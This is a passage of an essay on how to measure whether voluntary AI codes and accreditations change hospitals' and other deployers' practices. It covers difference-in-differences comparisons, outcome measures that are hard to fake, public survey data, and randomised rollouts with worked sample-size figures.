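The next step is to follow members and non-members over time, as researchers did with chemical plants. For example, an association could record the share of hospitals that test their AI tools on local patients, once before its code begins and again two years later.

| | Before the code | Two years later | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 40% | 60% | +20 |
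| Non-members | 20% | 35% | +15 |
| Gap | 20 points | 25 points | +5 |

The estimated effect of the code is 5 points, because members improved by 20 points and non-members improved by 15 without joining. If the association has 200 members, that is about ten hospitals that test their tools because of the code. An association might advertise the full 20-point rise or the 25-point gap between members and non-members, but the rise includes the 15 points that non-members also gained, and members were already 20 points ahead.

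The estimate assumes that members would also have improved by 15 points without the code. Nobody can observe this, but earlier data can make it more or less believable. The assumption would be reasonable if members and non-members had improved at the same pace for several years before the code. If members had already been gaining 5 points more than non-members every two years, the code probably had no effect.

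The result also depends on whether "the same pace" means percentage points or proportions. Non-members went from 20% to 35%, an increase of three-quarters. If members had grown by the same proportion, they would have gone from 40% to 70%, and the code would seem to have lowered their figure by 10 points. I think points make more sense here, because a group that starts at 40% can't grow by as large a multiple before reaching 100%. But researchers should choose the measure before they see the results, or they could pick whichever one makes the code look more effective.

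A study should also compare members with non-members that are as similar as possible. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that hospitals were much more likely to use AI if they belonged to a hospital group or used patient records software from Epic, the market leader. Better-resourced hospitals may also be the first to seek certification. A certified hospital that belongs to a group and uses Epic should therefore be compared with an uncertified hospital that also does both. Otherwise, an improvement in Epic's testing tools could be mistaken for an effect of the code.

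Non-members may also benefit from the code. The Joint Commission and CHAI published their guidance openly, so a hospital can follow it without applying for the certificate. If the guidance produced 10 of the non-members' 15 points, the comparison would miss most of its effect and mainly measure what the certificate added. To detect the effect of the guidance itself, researchers would need hospitals that had never seen it, perhaps in another country, but those would differ in many other ways.

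### What to record

The share of its AI tools that a hospital has tested is a sensible first measure, but it can mislead when hospitals are adopting AI quickly. Richwine and colleagues report that the share of hospitals using generative AI more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, to 77%. If a hospital tested 8 of its 10 tools one year and 12 of 20 the next, its rate would fall from 80% to 60% even though it tested more tools. Researchers should therefore record the number of tools as well as the percentage, and give more weight to tools that could seriously hurt someone.

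They also need measures that are harder to fake than a written policy.

| Outcome | How to measure it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Local testing | Ask for the dated results for a random sample of tools | The hospital may have chosen an easy test |
| Retesting after updates | Compare the vendor's update dates with the test dates | A quick retest may be a shallow one |
| Staff catching AI errors | Give staff past cases that include known AI errors | Staff may be more careful if they know it is a test |
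| Tools rejected or withdrawn | Read the AI committee's decisions | A hospital that chooses well may have few to reject |
| Harm to patients | Check records for missed diagnoses, by age and other groups | Serious errors may be too rare to compare |

Testing whether staff catch the AI's errors comes closest to showing whether a code has changed daily work. For example, researchers could give radiologists 100 old scans with the AI's findings attached, ten of them wrong. If radiologists at hospitals newly certified under the code went from catching five errors to eight, while those elsewhere stayed at five, that would be good evidence that the code had an effect. The test would put no patients at risk, because doctors would already have treated the people scanned.

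Other deployers need different measures. Researchers could send an employer pairs of made-up applications that differ only in the applicant's age, and count how many older and younger applicants its hiring tool accepts. A security firm's clients could check whether its reports disclose the AI use in its records.

Studies should also record an activity the code doesn't mention. If hospitals start testing diagnostic tools because the code requires it, they might take staff away from checking medication errors. A study that measured only AI testing would count this as a success.

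### Why public data matter

Researchers could test the effect of Responsible Care because the government's emissions database, the Toxics Release Inventory, covered both members and non-members and began before the code did. The chemical association could withhold its membership records, but it didn't control the data on each plant's emissions, which anyone could look up.

AI deployers have no equivalent. For US hospitals, the closest is the technology survey, which anyone can buy. The American Hospital Association (2026) asks hospitals what share of their predictive and generative AI tools has been checked for accuracy and bias using their own data. It also asks whether they routinely use particular kinds of tool, such as an algorithm that flags bleeding in head scans, so researchers could compare hospitals that use AI for the same job.

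The questionnaire has no question about AI codes or certificates. Researchers might be able to match the answers to a list of certified hospitals, but adding a question would make this easier and could also identify hospitals that follow the guidance without a certificate. The 2026 answers will probably come too early to show much about certification, because previous surveys ran from spring to autumn and the certificate only became available in June. They would still be a valuable record of what hospitals did before applying.

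Reports of AI errors would be a poor substitute for this kind of data when judging a code. Taylor (2026) writes in *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* that healthcare providers can now report AI-related risks to ECRI, a patient safety organisation. These reports could help other hospitals avoid the same mistakes, but they don't show how many errors each hospital makes. If one hospital has 20 AI errors and reports 15, while another has 50 and reports 5, the safer hospital will look three times as dangerous. A code that encouraged honest reporting could therefore appear to increase its members' errors.

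New York's hiring law shows that making deployers publish data isn't enough if nobody collects it. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding and processing the audits because they knew of no public collection. Some employers and auditors posted new audits at the same web address as the old ones, which erased the earlier results. One report disappeared before the researchers could verify it. They recommend a central collection that keeps old audits and uses a standard format. An association could build one for its members, but researchers also need data on non-members, which a regulator is more likely to be able to get.

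### Letting chance decide who goes first

A randomised rollout would handle selection effects much better than matching, and it could be fairly simple for an accreditor that can't inspect every applicant at once. Suppose 200 radiology facilities apply and the accreditor can review 100 a year. It could measure all 200, draw lots for the first 100 places, and measure all 200 again a year later, before reviewing the rest. All 200 wanted the accreditation, so keenness to join can't explain a difference between the two groups.

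The American College of Radiology could choose the ten pilot sites for its AI accreditation at random from a longer list of volunteers. This would be fair, but ten sites are too few to measure an effect of ordinary size. If six of the ten pilot sites tested their tools locally, compared with four of ten still waiting, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. The pilot would be better used to find out which measures work, so that the College can randomise the order of a larger rollout.

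Smaller effects take more facilities to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60% in the share of facilities that test their AI, a simple comparison needs about 100 facilities in each arm. For a rise from 55% to 60%, it needs about 1,500. The US has only about 4,400 general hospitals outside the federal government, so an effect that small would be hard to detect among hospitals. Researchers could use fewer hospitals if they measured each one before and after, or if they chose a more detailed outcome than whether a hospital tests at all. They would need more if hospitals in the same hospital group share policies, and in that case it would make sense to randomise whole hospital groups.

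Waiting can change behaviour too. A facility that expects a review next year might start preparing now, which would make the accreditation look less effective than it is. Or it might put off buying testing software until its turn comes, which would exaggerate the effect. Researchers could check for both by asking the waiting facilities what they have bought or postponed.

A lottery among applicants also can't measure the code's effect on organisations that never apply, which may need it most. To learn about them, an association could choose small hospitals at random, offer them free help with applying, and compare all the hospitals that got the offer with all those that didn't. As in Boudreau's factory experiment, the results might depend on how well each organisation is managed, so the study should measure that at the start.

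An association could use the same approach to find out which part of its code works. It might give every member the rules but randomly choose half for unannounced inspections, or for a day of technical help. If inspections made a large difference and the written rules made almost none, the association would know to spend its money on inspections.

The association shouldn't run the study alone, because it has an interest in the answer. Before the lottery, it could give outside researchers its membership records, agree with them on the main outcome to measure, and promise to let them publish whatever they find. Members might object, since the study could show that their certificate is worth little. The association could let members keep their individual results private, as long as the researchers can publish the overall effect.
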